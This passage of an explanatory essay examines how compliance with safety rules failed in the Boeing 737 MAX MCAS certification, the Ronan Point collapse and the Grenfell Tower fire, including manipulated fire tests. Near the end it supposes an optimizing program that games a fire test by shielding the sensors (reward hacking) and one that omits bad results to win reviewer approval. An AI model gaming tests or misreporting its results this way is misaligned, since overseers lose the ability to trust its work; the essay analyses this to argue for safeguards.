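| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

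If engineers mistakenly rate a catastrophic failure as hazardous, they are allowed to let it happen 100 times as often. If they rate it as major, the limit is 10,000 times as often, and a single broken part is allowed to cause it. Few errors in estimating a failure rate are that large. Yet the FAA describes the classification as "necessarily qualitative". Engineers imagine a function failing, work out what the crew would notice and do, and decide how the flight would probably end.

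A failure's severity class also determines how thoroughly it is analysed. Hazardous and catastrophic failures usually need a detailed safety analysis, but for a major failure it is often enough to compare the system with one on an earlier aircraft. Rating a failure too low can therefore mean that no one does the analysis that would have revealed the mistake.

A failure's severity rating often depends on the pilots. It may be only major if they can easily correct it, but catastrophic if they don't. The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet put a number on the chance of pilot error. If a failure is easy to recognize and the response isn't too much work, FAA guidance lets the analyst assume that the crew will respond correctly, which in effect sets the chance of pilot error at zero in the calculation.

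### How Boeing rated MCAS

The 737 MAX, certified in 2017, is a version of the Boeing 737 with larger engines. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, explains that the MAX needed MCAS to satisfy a rule on how the controls must feel near a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like older 737s that their pilots would not need simulator training.

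In 2012 Boeing simulated what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it shouldn't. At that time, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Pilots could hold the aircraft steady by pulling on the control column, and Boeing rated the failure as major in normal flight. KNKT adds that Boeing rated it as hazardous in the wider range of conditions that includes tight turns.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement of the stabilizer and counter it with the control column. It also assumed they would then immediately "trim", using switches on the control wheel to move the stabilizer back until they no longer had to pull on the column. If the problem continued, they would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment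 Process* and says they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. According to KNKT, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds.

The simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the sensor fault that would have caused it. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. An airline crew would have to identify the stabilizer problem amid these other warnings, which the test pilots did not face.

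In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on MCAS's movement of the stabilizer at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because flight tests had shown that the aircraft needed more help from MCAS at those speeds. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could move it to its limit. Boeing reviewed the hazard rating and kept it at major. It is unclear how well Boeing tested the larger movement. The NTSB says pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the simulator. KNKT says in one chapter that pilots tried the larger movement and rated it minor, but in another that Boeing never simulated 2.5 degrees.

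MCAS could also activate again five seconds after a pilot had trimmed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would correct each one fully before the next.

### One sensor

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Because the rating was major, Boeing didn't have to draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. KNKT believes formal failure analysis could have revealed the weakness in the design.

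KNKT also compared the sensor's failure rate with the limits. It estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the first crash, with two sensors on each aircraft and one sensor failure in that time. That rate, one failure per million sensor-hours, is well within the limit for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one.

The 737's longer record gives a better estimate of the failure rate than a single failure does. In 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing counted 25 cases of the stick shaker activating during or shortly after takeoff, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is about one per 10 million flight hours. The true rate of sensor failures was probably higher, since this count leaves out failures later in a flight.

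Relying on one sensor was therefore acceptable if the failure was major, doubtful if it was hazardous and forbidden if it was catastrophic. A program given only the "major" classification and the fact that sensors add cost and weight would also have chosen one sensor. Using the longer record, it could have reported a failure rate one hundredth of the rule's limit.

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly replaced sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. After 12 activations over about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the crew cut power to the stabilizer's motor and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The captain's log entry mentioned neither the stick shaker nor the runaway stabilizer, and the maintenance engineer didn't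 find the faulty sensor.

The next morning the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. The captain had pulled back within two seconds of the first activation, much as Boeing expected, but did not trim until MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for 10 seconds. The NTSB counts more than 20 further activations over about six minutes. The captain countered them until he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The force on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, although certification rules allow no more than 75, even briefly.

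On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346. One angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the other. The FAA had already ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a faulty sensor and instruct pilots to cut power to the stabilizer motor. The preliminary data suggest that the crew did so, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. They apparently restored the power later, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

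In Boeing's defense, other people also made mistakes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the incomplete log entry and the single sensor. KNKT also found that the first officer had struggled with aircraft handling in training. But the major rating relied on ordinary crews responding correctly within seconds. Of the three crews known from these investigations to have faced the failure, only the Denpasar crew recovered, and it needed more than three minutes and had an extra pilot to help. The other two crashed.

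### Compliance, judgment and disclosure

Much of what Boeing did complied with the rules. KNKT says that Boeing followed the FAA's recommended procedure for safety assessments, which didn't require a fault tree for a failure rated as major.

The investigators did find some departures from the requirements. The certified design included an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the fault after the MAX entered service, decided it wasn't a safety issue, and scheduled a correction for the next software update. Boeing also failed to update the stabilizer's safety assessment when it raised MCAS's limit to 2.5 degrees.

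Whether MCAS complied on other points is less clear. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force at the time, a single failure should not "significantly reduce the capability of the airplane" or the crew's ability to cope. A major failure, by definition, significantly reduces safety margins or capabilities. Read strictly, the guidance would therefore have discouraged letting one sensor cause a major failure, although the FAA's current text forbids single failures only where the result is catastrophic. Another rule requires that pilots be able to counter a control failure without exceptional skill or strength. Whether MCAS met that rule depended on the same assumptions about pilots as its severity rating did.

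The most serious errors were in judgment. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a press release that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabilizer as separate safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

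Poor disclosure made the errors harder to catch. In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS and began proposing to leave it out of the pilots' manual and training. Boeing argued that MCAS worked automatically and that pilots would not encounter it in normal operation. The FAA accepted this, but according to KNKT nobody formally recorded the reasoning. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the extension, but the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known.

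After the crashes, the FAA set up a panel with experts from NASA and other countries' regulators, which reported in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019) reports that the panel found the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel thought the FAA knew too little about MCAS to have properly assessed Boeing's certification work.

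In a January 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request.

### Can anyone show one in a billion?

Testing cannot show that a failure is this rare. If a system fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below one in a billion, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would take more than 340 years, and a change to the design could mean starting again. Even the 240 million flight hours of the 737 are less than a tenth of the hours needed.

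NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about software in 1993. They also considered whether several versions of a program, written by different teams, could back each other up. That would help only if the versions failed independently, and showing independence to the required level would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what an observer should believe after a successful test. If the observer starts with no preference among failure rates, then after t hours without a failure, belief in a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt). The chance of another t hours without a failure, averaged over that belief, is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives only even odds of getting through the next thousand. The observer can be more confident only by starting with other strong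 evidence.

The FAA accepts that engineers can't test every state of a complex system, so it relies on "development assurance", which means controlling how they specify, write, review and test the system. The process is stricter for failures rated more severe, so it also depends on the severity rating. It may not have helped with MCAS, because the software broadly did what Boeing had specified, and a program without errors would still have pushed the nose down when the sensor was wrong.

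If nobody can demonstrate such a low rate, the safety of airliners needs another explanation. The sociologist John Downer argues in the book *Rational Accidents* that tests and models can't establish extreme reliability in advance, because someone always has to judge whether they resemble real flight closely enough. In his account, airliners became safe because manufacturers changed their designs slowly, large fleets flew for many years, and investigators learned from each accident. Engineers can be confident in a new airliner largely because it resembles older ones whose faults are already known.

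The MAX seemed to fit this pattern because it was the latest version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing treated MCAS as an extension of an existing trim system and relied on an existing emergency procedure. But on older 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose down. KNKT says Boeing had to disable this feature while MCAS was active. MCAS also stopped and started, whereas a typical runaway stabilizer keeps moving. The 737's long record was therefore poor evidence about MCAS, even though most of the aircraft was familiar.

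Supporters of the rules can reply that engineers don't need to measure a one-in-a-billion event if they design systems so that no single failure is catastrophic. Suppose a system fails only if two sensors fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can check that rate with about 300,000 hours of testing, and if the failures are independent, both sensors will fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice or a maintenance error, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the rule allows. The FAA therefore requires a separate search for common causes, which depends on engineers thinking of them.

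Boeing's redesign of MCAS follows this approach. The FAA explained that MCAS can't operate if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it can operate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved (Shepardson, 2019). The sensors differed by 21 degrees on one accident flight and 59 degrees on the other, so the new limit would have kept MCAS off on both.

The accident record is good evidence that the whole set of practices works, including the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. It is much weaker evidence for the calculated probabilities, because engineers have always used them together with the other practices. The calculations are still worth doing. Nobody could have verified the final number in a fault tree for MCAS, but drawing the tree would probably have led someone to ask why the system relied on only one sensor.

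European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion rule to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The federation derives the figure from a hundred possible fatal failures on "a typical large aircraft". A small electric aircraft may have many more or fewer, and its design doesn't have decades of airline service behind it.

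### What the law changed

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, which would have covered MCAS. The Act also barred the FAA from approving new airliners after 2022 unless they had a modern system to help pilots prioritize alerts. Congress later exempted the remaining MAX models, on condition that Boeing improve the angle-of-attack system across the MAX fleet.

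The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) took effect on September 26, 2024. The rule came after the 737 MAX crashes, but it grew out of working groups that had finished by 2010, and the NTSB recommendations it addresses are all older than the MAX. It mainly targets latent failures, such as a broken backup that nobody notices until the main part also fails.

An example in the FAA guidance shows why a limit on the overall probability wasn't enough. On a given flight, a main part has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of failing, and its backup has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being broken already, so the combined probability is one in a billion. The design still fails the new rule, which limits the chance that the backup is already broken to 1 in 1,000. The rule also limits the main part's chance of failing once the backup has failed to about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. A program searching for the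 cheapest combination can therefore no longer offset an unreliable backup with a very reliable main part.

These limits would not have stopped MCAS if Boeing had still rated its failure as major. They apply only to failures that can combine into a catastrophe, and the rule bans single failures only when they would be catastrophic, so a design that relied on one sensor could still have passed.

Under the guidance on pilots, manufacturers should now verify that pilots will recognize a failure and can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. They should also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all. They should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and in complex cases may need to confirm the result in a simulator. Once they have done this, the FAA still lets them assume a correct response. A program could check that a failure is rare enough for its severity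 rating, but testing the pilot response assumed in that rating still requires pilots who don't know which failure is coming.

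## Ronan Point, Grenfell Tower and the limits of compliance

Boeing's engineers followed most of the rules when they designed MCAS, and made their worst errors on questions the rules left to them. Two London tower blocks failed in other ways. Ronan Point met the building regulations of its day, but an explosion in one flat brought down an entire corner of the building. Grenfell Tower's new outer walls broke the regulations, yet nobody who designed, sold or inspected them stopped the work.

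### A hazard missing from the rules

Ronan Point was a 22-story block of flats that had only just opened. Its builders had stacked factory-made concrete panels with no separate frame to hold them up. Early on May 16, 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor lit a match and ignited gas that was leaking from a faulty nut near the cooker. The explosion blew out the load-bearing wall at the corner of the building. The floors above lost their support and fell, and their weight and impact brought down the floors below, one after another. Four people died. Engineers call this kind of failure "progressive collapse".

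A tribunal of inquiry reported that autumn. The housing minister told MPs that the collapse was inherent in the building's design and not the result of bad workmanship (Hansard, 1968). The council had certified that the block complied with the by-laws then in force. The minister accepted that those by-laws had been unsatisfactory, but he said that this judgment relied on hindsight and blamed nobody.

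A European committee on concrete had warned of progressive collapse in buildings made of large panels, in a report circulated in July 1967. The tribunal thought that Britain's Building Research Station had failed to pass the warning on. A minister disputed this in Parliament (Hansard, 1968), because one of the station's senior staff sat on the committee and copies of the report had gone out in Britain within weeks.

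Preventing the collapse at Ronan Point would not have cost much. Building (1968), a trade magazine, reported that a consulting engineer thought reinforcement between the panels could turn such a block into a rigid "egg-box" and add about 5% to the cost. Another engineer told the tribunal that anyone working on these buildings had to rely on "judgment and skill", because no code of practice covered them.

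The tribunal found a "blind spot" among many of the people involved. It said designers "fell victims to the belief" that a building that complied with the regulations and codes must be safe (quoted in *What went wrong and why*, Building, 1968). Code writers assume that a competent user will notice what the code leaves out, but the designers at Ronan Point assumed that the code was complete.

The finding about workmanship was probably too generous. In 1984 consultants found gaps in the mortar and concrete at the joints between walls and floors. The Building Research Establishment's *The structure of Ronan Point and other Taylor Woodrow-Anglian buildings* (1985) cautiously assumed that only half the width of the mortar was sound, which doubles the stress in it. Since its repair the block had carried its ordinary loads without visible distress, but the report judged the safety margin at the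 ends of the lower walls unacceptable. The council decided to demolish the block.

### Putting a number on "disproportionate"

After the collapse, the government told councils to check every large-panel block of more than six stories. Councils had to show either that a block would stand after losing a section of wall, because the load had another path to the ground, or that its structure could resist a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch (34 kilonewtons per square meter). Half that pressure was enough for a block without gas. In 1970, rules based on the same pressure became part of the regulations for new buildings of five or more stories.

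A pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square meter exerts a force of 255 kilonewtons on a wall panel 3 meters wide and 2.5 meters high, about the weight of 26 metric tons. The Building Research Establishment says that officials chose this pressure as a practical target "in the absence of unequivocal objective data", and calls it arbitrary. Gas explosions in buildings rarely exceed 20 kilonewtons per square meter, so the standard covers most of them, but the theoretical maximum is about 700. The Ronan Point explosion, which led to the standard, may have exceeded it. A judge later found that the explosion had reached the equivalent of 84, though an appeal court considered it unusually violent for a home.

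The lower figure for blocks without gas was based on the strength of the existing buildings. It was roughly the upward pressure at which a typical ceiling slab in Ronan Point would fail, and a higher target would have required new slabs.

Engineers still use the figure of 34 kilonewtons per square meter. *Approved Document A Structure* (2013), the official guidance on structures in England, lets the designer of a block of flats with five to 15 stories either tie the floors, columns and walls together to a specified strength or use "notional removal". This means deleting each supporting column or length of wall from the calculation, one at a time, and checking what would fall. The collapse may not affect more than 15% of a story's floor area or 100 square meters, whichever is smaller, and may not spread beyond the adjacent stories. If the collapse would exceed these limits, the designer must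 treat the missing piece as a "key element" and make it strong enough to resist 34 kilonewtons per square meter.

The limit on spreading is important because the 15% limit on area alone might not have ruled out the 1968 collapse, which affected about 9% of Ronan Point's floor area. That collapse was disproportionate because it ran the height of the building. In a 2011 review for the government, the engineering firm Arup described "disproportionate" as merely a judgment that an observer makes about the consequences. The guidance turns that judgment into an area that a program can measure.

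Suppose a story has an area of 600 square meters, so the limit is 90 square meters, and removing one column would bring down 120. The designer could rearrange the beams so that less would fall, or keep the layout and strengthen the column. If the column is 0.4 meters wide and 3 meters tall and has no cladding attached, the required pressure produces a force of only 41 kilonewtons, about the weight of four metric tons. Strengthening the column would probably be cheaper, so a program that minimizes cost would choose that option. The building would comply, but a bigger explosion or a heavy truck could still destroy the column and bring down everything it supports.

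Officials fitted later versions of these rules to earlier ones, much as American code writers calibrated load factors to existing buildings. DTLR's *Guidance on Robustness and Provision Against Accidental Actions*, a 1999 study for the government, called the existing limits arbitrary. It proposed classes based on risk and consequences, but set their boundaries to match current requirements as closely as possible. It then tested the scheme on 80 types of building, partly to make sure that the rules would not cover many more of them.

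The same study estimated that the rules protected about 1.5 million people and prevented one or two deaths a year. The arithmetic looks wrong. The study used an accident rate of 0.002, which would normally mean 0.002 deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. At that rate, about one of the 1.5 million people would die every four years, even if they never left their buildings. The risk to any one building is just as uncertain. The tribunal put the chance of significant damage to a block like Ronan Point at 2% over 60 years. A 1982 letter published by the Institution of Structural Engineers put it at about one in 2,000, a fortieth of the tribunal's figure.

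The 1999 study also found that most design software of the time ignored robustness, so an inexperienced user could overlook the stability of the whole building. The engineers, architects and inspectors the researchers consulted had mixed views on this, and the study did not treat it as a major concern for robustness.

Rules also need someone to enforce them. As far as officials could establish, the ministry never asked councils to report what they had done about each block after 1968 (Hansard, 1984). The Grenfell Tower fire in June 2017 frightened tenants of the Ledbury towers, four 14-story blocks in south London built by the same company as Ronan Point. They complained about cracks, and the council began an investigation, which Arup carried out that year. Global Construction Review reports that strengthening due more than 40 years earlier had never been done, which left the blocks at risk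 of progressive collapse in a gas explosion.

### The rules for an outer wall

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-story block in west London, spread up the building's new cladding and killed 72 people.

The Building Regulations require that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position. Like ALARP, this is a duty to achieve a result, and somebody has to judge what is adequate. Designers could follow official guidance, Approved Document B, to show that they had complied. Many people in the industry treated this guidance as the definitive rule, although following it did not guarantee compliance.

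The guidance gave two main ways for a tall building's walls to comply. The first set a standard for each part of the wall. The outer surface needed a British rating of "Class 0" or a European rating of class B or better, and the insulation and any "filler material" had to be of limited combustibility, meaning they hardly burn. The second was a fire test on a complete wall.

Class 0 ratings come from small laboratory tests. One measures how much heat a sample 225 millimeters square gives off when heated, and another measures how far flames travel across a surface. Grenfell's panels had a 3-millimeter core of polyethylene, a common plastic, between two sheets of aluminum half a millimeter thick. Each square meter held nearly 3 kilograms of plastic, which gives off about as much heat when it burns as the same weight of gasoline. The aluminum can shield the plastic in a small test, but in a large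 fire it melts or comes loose and the plastic burns.

For the large-scale test, engineers build a wall more than 8 meters high and light a stack of timber in an opening at its base. The wall fails if sensors 5 meters above the opening record a temperature rise of more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds during the first 15 minutes. This is a much better imitation of a real fire, but the result applies only to the exact wall tested, not to one with a different panel in front of the same insulation or a wider gap between them.

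### How manufacturers obtained and used test results

Arconic made the panels. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of its final report, traces the claim that they were Class 0 to a test in January 1997. The panel in that test was an earlier product with a core made in the United States, while the panel on Grenfell Tower had a different plastic in its core and different coatings. One Arconic manager said he had no reason to think the two would burn differently, but the inquiry doubted this. The laboratory had stated in its report that the results applied only to the specimens it tested.

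In July 2006 Arconic's British sales representative wrote to senior colleagues that the old certificate did not cover the current product. He admitted that the company had been giving customers certificates for other products to see whether that would satisfy them. In response, Arconic arranged tests on two other panels, but apparently not on this one.

Arconic sold the panels flat, and specialist firms then either riveted them to a frame or folded them into shallow boxes, called cassettes, that hang on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms. The riveted panel reached class B, but the cassette, the form later used on Grenfell Tower, burned far faster. Arconic disclosed the riveted result to the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certification body, but withheld the cassette result. In January 2008 the Board certified that the panels could be regarded as having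 a Class 0 surface. The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger from the market. Arconic denies that it misled anyone or sold an unsafe product.

In the European test, the laboratory averages the results from at least three specimens. If the average is too high, the manufacturer can test two more, drop the highest and lowest of the five results, and average the rest. Suppose the limit is 120 and the first three specimens score 100, 110 and 180. Their average is 130, so the product fails. If the next two score 105 and 115, the laboratory discards the 100 and the 180, and the product passes with an average of 110. The rule is a sensible way to deal with an outlier, but it allows a retest only for products that have failed.

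Two insulation manufacturers used the large-scale test. Kingspan passed it in 2005 with a foam called K15 behind a particular cladding, then marketed K15 for tall buildings in general. It changed the foam in 2006, and walls with the new version failed badly in 2007 and 2008, but Kingspan kept relying on the 2005 result. The company has acknowledged serious failings but denies that they caused the fire. Kingspan's success encouraged a competitor, Celotex, to seek the same market.

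A wall containing Celotex's foam failed the test in early 2014. For a second attempt that May, the company hid fire-resisting boards behind the cladding, near the temperature sensors. The wall passed, and the report from the testing laboratory, by then the privatized successor to the government's Building Research Establishment, did not mention the boards. The inquiry called this a dishonest scheme and found the laboratory complicit. Celotex then sold the foam as suitable for tall buildings, and most of Grenfell's insulation was Celotex.

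### Reliance on certificates

In April 2014 Arconic sent the panel certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, which passed it to Rydon, the main contractor, and Studio E, the architect. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry describes such certificates as a "powerful marketing tool", because customers took them as independent assurance. A careful reader would have seen that this one described only the panel's surface, but nobody commissioned a test of the complete wall.

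The inquiry criticized everyone in this chain. It found that Studio E had a cavalier attitude to the fire regulations and that Harley had not concerned itself enough with fire safety at any stage. The consultancy Exova had drafted a fire strategy but never completed it, and the others did not press for the missing part about the outer walls. The council's building inspectors, whose job was to catch these failings, did not make sure that the design complied. Each firm seems to have thought that fire safety was another's responsibility. The 1999 study had described the same risk in "design and build" contracts, under which nobody may be responsible for the stability of the whole structure.

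Government officials had better information than the designers. In 2001 they received the result of a large-scale test in which panels with a polyethylene core had burned violently, but they did not publish it and left Class 0 in the guidance. They also knew that the guidance was unclear, because in July 2014 industry representatives told an official that readers disagreed about whether "filler material" included the core of a panel. He agreed to publish a clarification, but the ministry had not done so when the tower burned. A few days after the fire, the ministry announced that the core did count as filler.

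### Four kinds of failure

Campbell objects in *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire* that the inquiry did not distinguish sufficiently between forms of non-compliance. The distinction matters to prosecutors and to anyone who wants to know which of these failures depended on dishonesty. In the table, "omission" means the rules did not address a hazard, and "ambiguity" means they could reasonably be read in more than one way. "Manipulation" means arranging a test, or using its result, so that a product looks safer than it is. "Breach" means failing to meet a requirement or duty that applied.

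| Finding | Kind | Could an optimizer with no wish to deceive repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule required Ronan Point to survive the loss of a wall | Omission | Yes |
| Class 0 did not measure how a whole wall burns | Omission | Yes |
| Officials kept Class 0 after the 2001 test | Omission | No, this was a regulator's decision |
| "Filler material" might or might not include a panel's core | Ambiguity | Yes, by taking the cheaper reading |
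| Officials did not publish the clarification | Ambiguity | No, this was a regulator's decision |
| Arconic used certificates for other products | Manipulation | Yes, if its records don't separate the products |
| Arconic disclosed only the better of two results | Manipulation | Yes, if it reports only its best result |
| Kingspan relied on a test of an older foam in one wall | Manipulation | Yes, if its records say only "passed" |
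| Celotex put fire-resisting boards near the sensors | Manipulation | Yes, if it also controls the test |
| The laboratory's report left out the boards | Manipulation | Yes, if the report has no place for them |
| Grenfell's walls did not adequately resist fire | Breach | Yes, if it checks only the guidance |
| Designers and inspectors did not check the walls properly | Breach | Yes, if each program assumes that another has checked |
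| Owners left the Ledbury towers unstrengthened | Breach of official advice | No, this was a failure to carry out known work |

Omissions in the rules are the easiest mistakes to repeat. A program that minimized the cost of Ronan Point under the by-laws of the time would not have spent an extra 5% on reinforcing the joints, because the by-laws did not require it. It would have had no information beyond the by-laws that could reveal the omission.

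Before a program can check a panel against the guidance, somebody has to decide what "filler" means. If the programmer decides that it doesn't include the panel's core, a polyethylene core passes, and nobody who sees the result will know that the word was ambiguous. If the program can select between readings, it will use the one that permits the cheaper panel. The guidance also allowed either British or European fire classes, so a program could try both and report whichever the panel passed.

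Much manipulation is selection, which doesn't require bad intent. Suppose a wall has a 20% chance of passing a test on each attempt. A company that makes five attempts and publishes only the best has a 67% chance of publishing a pass. The program in the first section that kept the best of 1,000 beams did the same thing without anyone intending it.

Hiding the boards required control over both the product and the test. If a program could choose the material for each part of a test wall and was rewarded only when the sensors stayed cool, protecting the areas around the sensors would be an obvious solution and an ordinary case of reward hacking. This would be much less likely if the program could change only the product, and somebody else built the test wall from whatever the factory was selling. Moving the sensors to places the program did not know about would also help.

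Celotex hid the boards because people would have objected to them, and Arconic withheld a result that would have hurt its sales. Neither incentive applies to a program whose score doesn't depend on reviewers' approval, and its log would normally show every failed run. That is an advantage over the companies at Grenfell, provided that someone asks for the log. If the score does depend on a reviewer's approval, the advantage shrinks, because leaving out bad news may raise the score.

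A program can also break the law while following every rule it has been given. The walls at Grenfell were unlawful because they did not adequately resist the spread of fire, and no checker can test for that directly. A program given the certificates, with Class 0 as its constraint, would have reported that the surface complied. The insulation should have been easier to catch, since it plainly wasn't of limited combustibility and the only large-scale test supporting it was on a different wall. A checker that compared the tested wall with the proposed one, part by part, would have rejected the insulation. Software can do this kind of comparison well, but it was left to busy designers and inspectors, who did not do it.

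### The repairs, and where they stand in 2026

Since December 2018 the regulations have banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals and student residences with a floor at least 18 meters above the ground. With some exceptions, such as seals and window frames, everything in the wall must meet European class A1 or A2. In 2022 ministers added hotels and hostels, and banned panels like those on Grenfell Tower from new work on buildings of any height. The main ban does not cover tall offices, which can still comply by passing the large-scale test.

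The government did not remove Class 0 and the related British classes from the guidance until March 2025, almost eight years after the fire. British tests of how long a wall or floor can withstand a fire will remain until September 2029.

The Building Safety Act 2022 gave the job of checking tall residential blocks to a new Building Safety Regulator. Anyone building a block at least 18 meters or seven stories high now needs the regulator's approval before construction starts and again before people move in. Clients, designers and contractors have legal duties to ensure that the work complies and the people doing it are competent. They must also keep a digital record of what they built, which would make it harder to swap products unnoticed. The regulator started out as part of HSE and became a separate body in January 2026. In the early years, its approvals took far longer than the 12-week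 target, and developers complained that this was holding up new homes.

The government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations in February 2025, nine of them only in principle, and has not finished acting on them. The Cabinet Office's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025) tracks the work on a public dashboard, last updated in October 2026.

Many existing buildings still have dangerous cladding. A bill now in Parliament is meant to speed up the removal of this cladding and includes criminal penalties for people who obstruct repairs, according to Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*. A committee of MPs was still questioning witnesses about the bill in November (Apps 2026, *Will the government’s new remediation bill actually work?*). Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect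 the bill to put more pressure on owners but leave some of the main causes of delay in place.

Nobody has yet stood trial over the Grenfell Tower fire. Police have given prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organizations, including the housing ministry, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). Lawyers say in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* that the number of possible defendants and the complicated chains of responsibility will make any case difficult.

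### Stricter rules or more responsibility

The ban is the better answer to what happened at Grenfell. It would have excluded both the panels and the foam, whatever the certificates implied, and an inspector needs little expertise to apply it. It is also harder to game, because a material either meets the European class or doesn't. Someone still has to check that the product on the building is the one the laboratory tested, since a stricter class would not have stopped Arconic from handing out certificates for a different panel.

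The ban has fairly clear drawbacks. It restricts timber, which some designers want to use to reduce carbon emissions, and it treats a safe design that contains combustible material the same as a dangerous one. It also depends on a sharp height threshold. A program that minimizes the cost of a block of flats may well keep it just below 18 meters, where the main ban no longer applies. The general duty to resist the spread of fire applies at every height, but the program can't check whether a design meets it.

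Professional responsibility worked poorly in both cases. The engineers of Ronan Point had no code for their type of building and were free to use their judgment, but most of them did not consider progressive collapse. Grenfell had an architect, a fire consultant, a cladding specialist, a main contractor and a building inspector, and each one's presence made it easier for the others to assume that the walls were safe. It might have helped to have one person who was answerable for the whole wall, had seen all the test results and could stop the work, whereas sharing responsibility among more people would not have helped much. The closest equivalent to such a person is the regulator's approval before construction, if its staff have the time and skill to examine the design rather than only check that the certificates are there.

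Expert advice on structures has gone in the opposite direction from the ban. Arup recommended limiting the use of prescriptive rules for tying a building together, reviewing the rules for key elements, and requiring evidence of competence from anyone who assesses the riskiest buildings. This is reasonable because a laboratory can measure whether a material burns, so a rule about materials covers most of the hazard, whereas robustness depends on how all the parts of a building work together. A designer can meet every rule about ties and columns and still produce a building that isn't robust. The Building Safety Regulator now has a duty to keep these standards under review, but in early 2026 the government's page for *Approved Document A* still offered the 2013 edition.

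## What happens when structures are optimized to the limit

Robustness rules help keep a damaged building standing, and so does spare capacity like that of the catalog beam in the first section. Surveys of steel-framed buildings have measured how much spare capacity they have.

### Spare capacity in real buildings

Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, analyzed the designs of 23 British buildings, mainly schools, offices and housing. They checked each beam for strength, buckling and sagging, and recorded its highest utilization. The average for 10,130 beams was 40%. Heavier beams had higher utilization, so the average by mass was 54%. Columns averaged 49%. Fewer than one beam in five was above 80%, and about twice as many were at 20% or less.

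The steps between catalog sizes explain little of this spare capacity. A standard beam has on average 85% of the capacity of the next size up, so designers who always picked the smallest adequate beam would use about 90% of its capacity on average. One of the 23 buildings reached 90% under ordinary commercial conditions. Moynihan and Allwood calculated that designers could have left out 36% of the beam steel without breaking the code. If British beams are typical, the same saving worldwide would avoid more than 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so there is a serious case for removing spare capacity.

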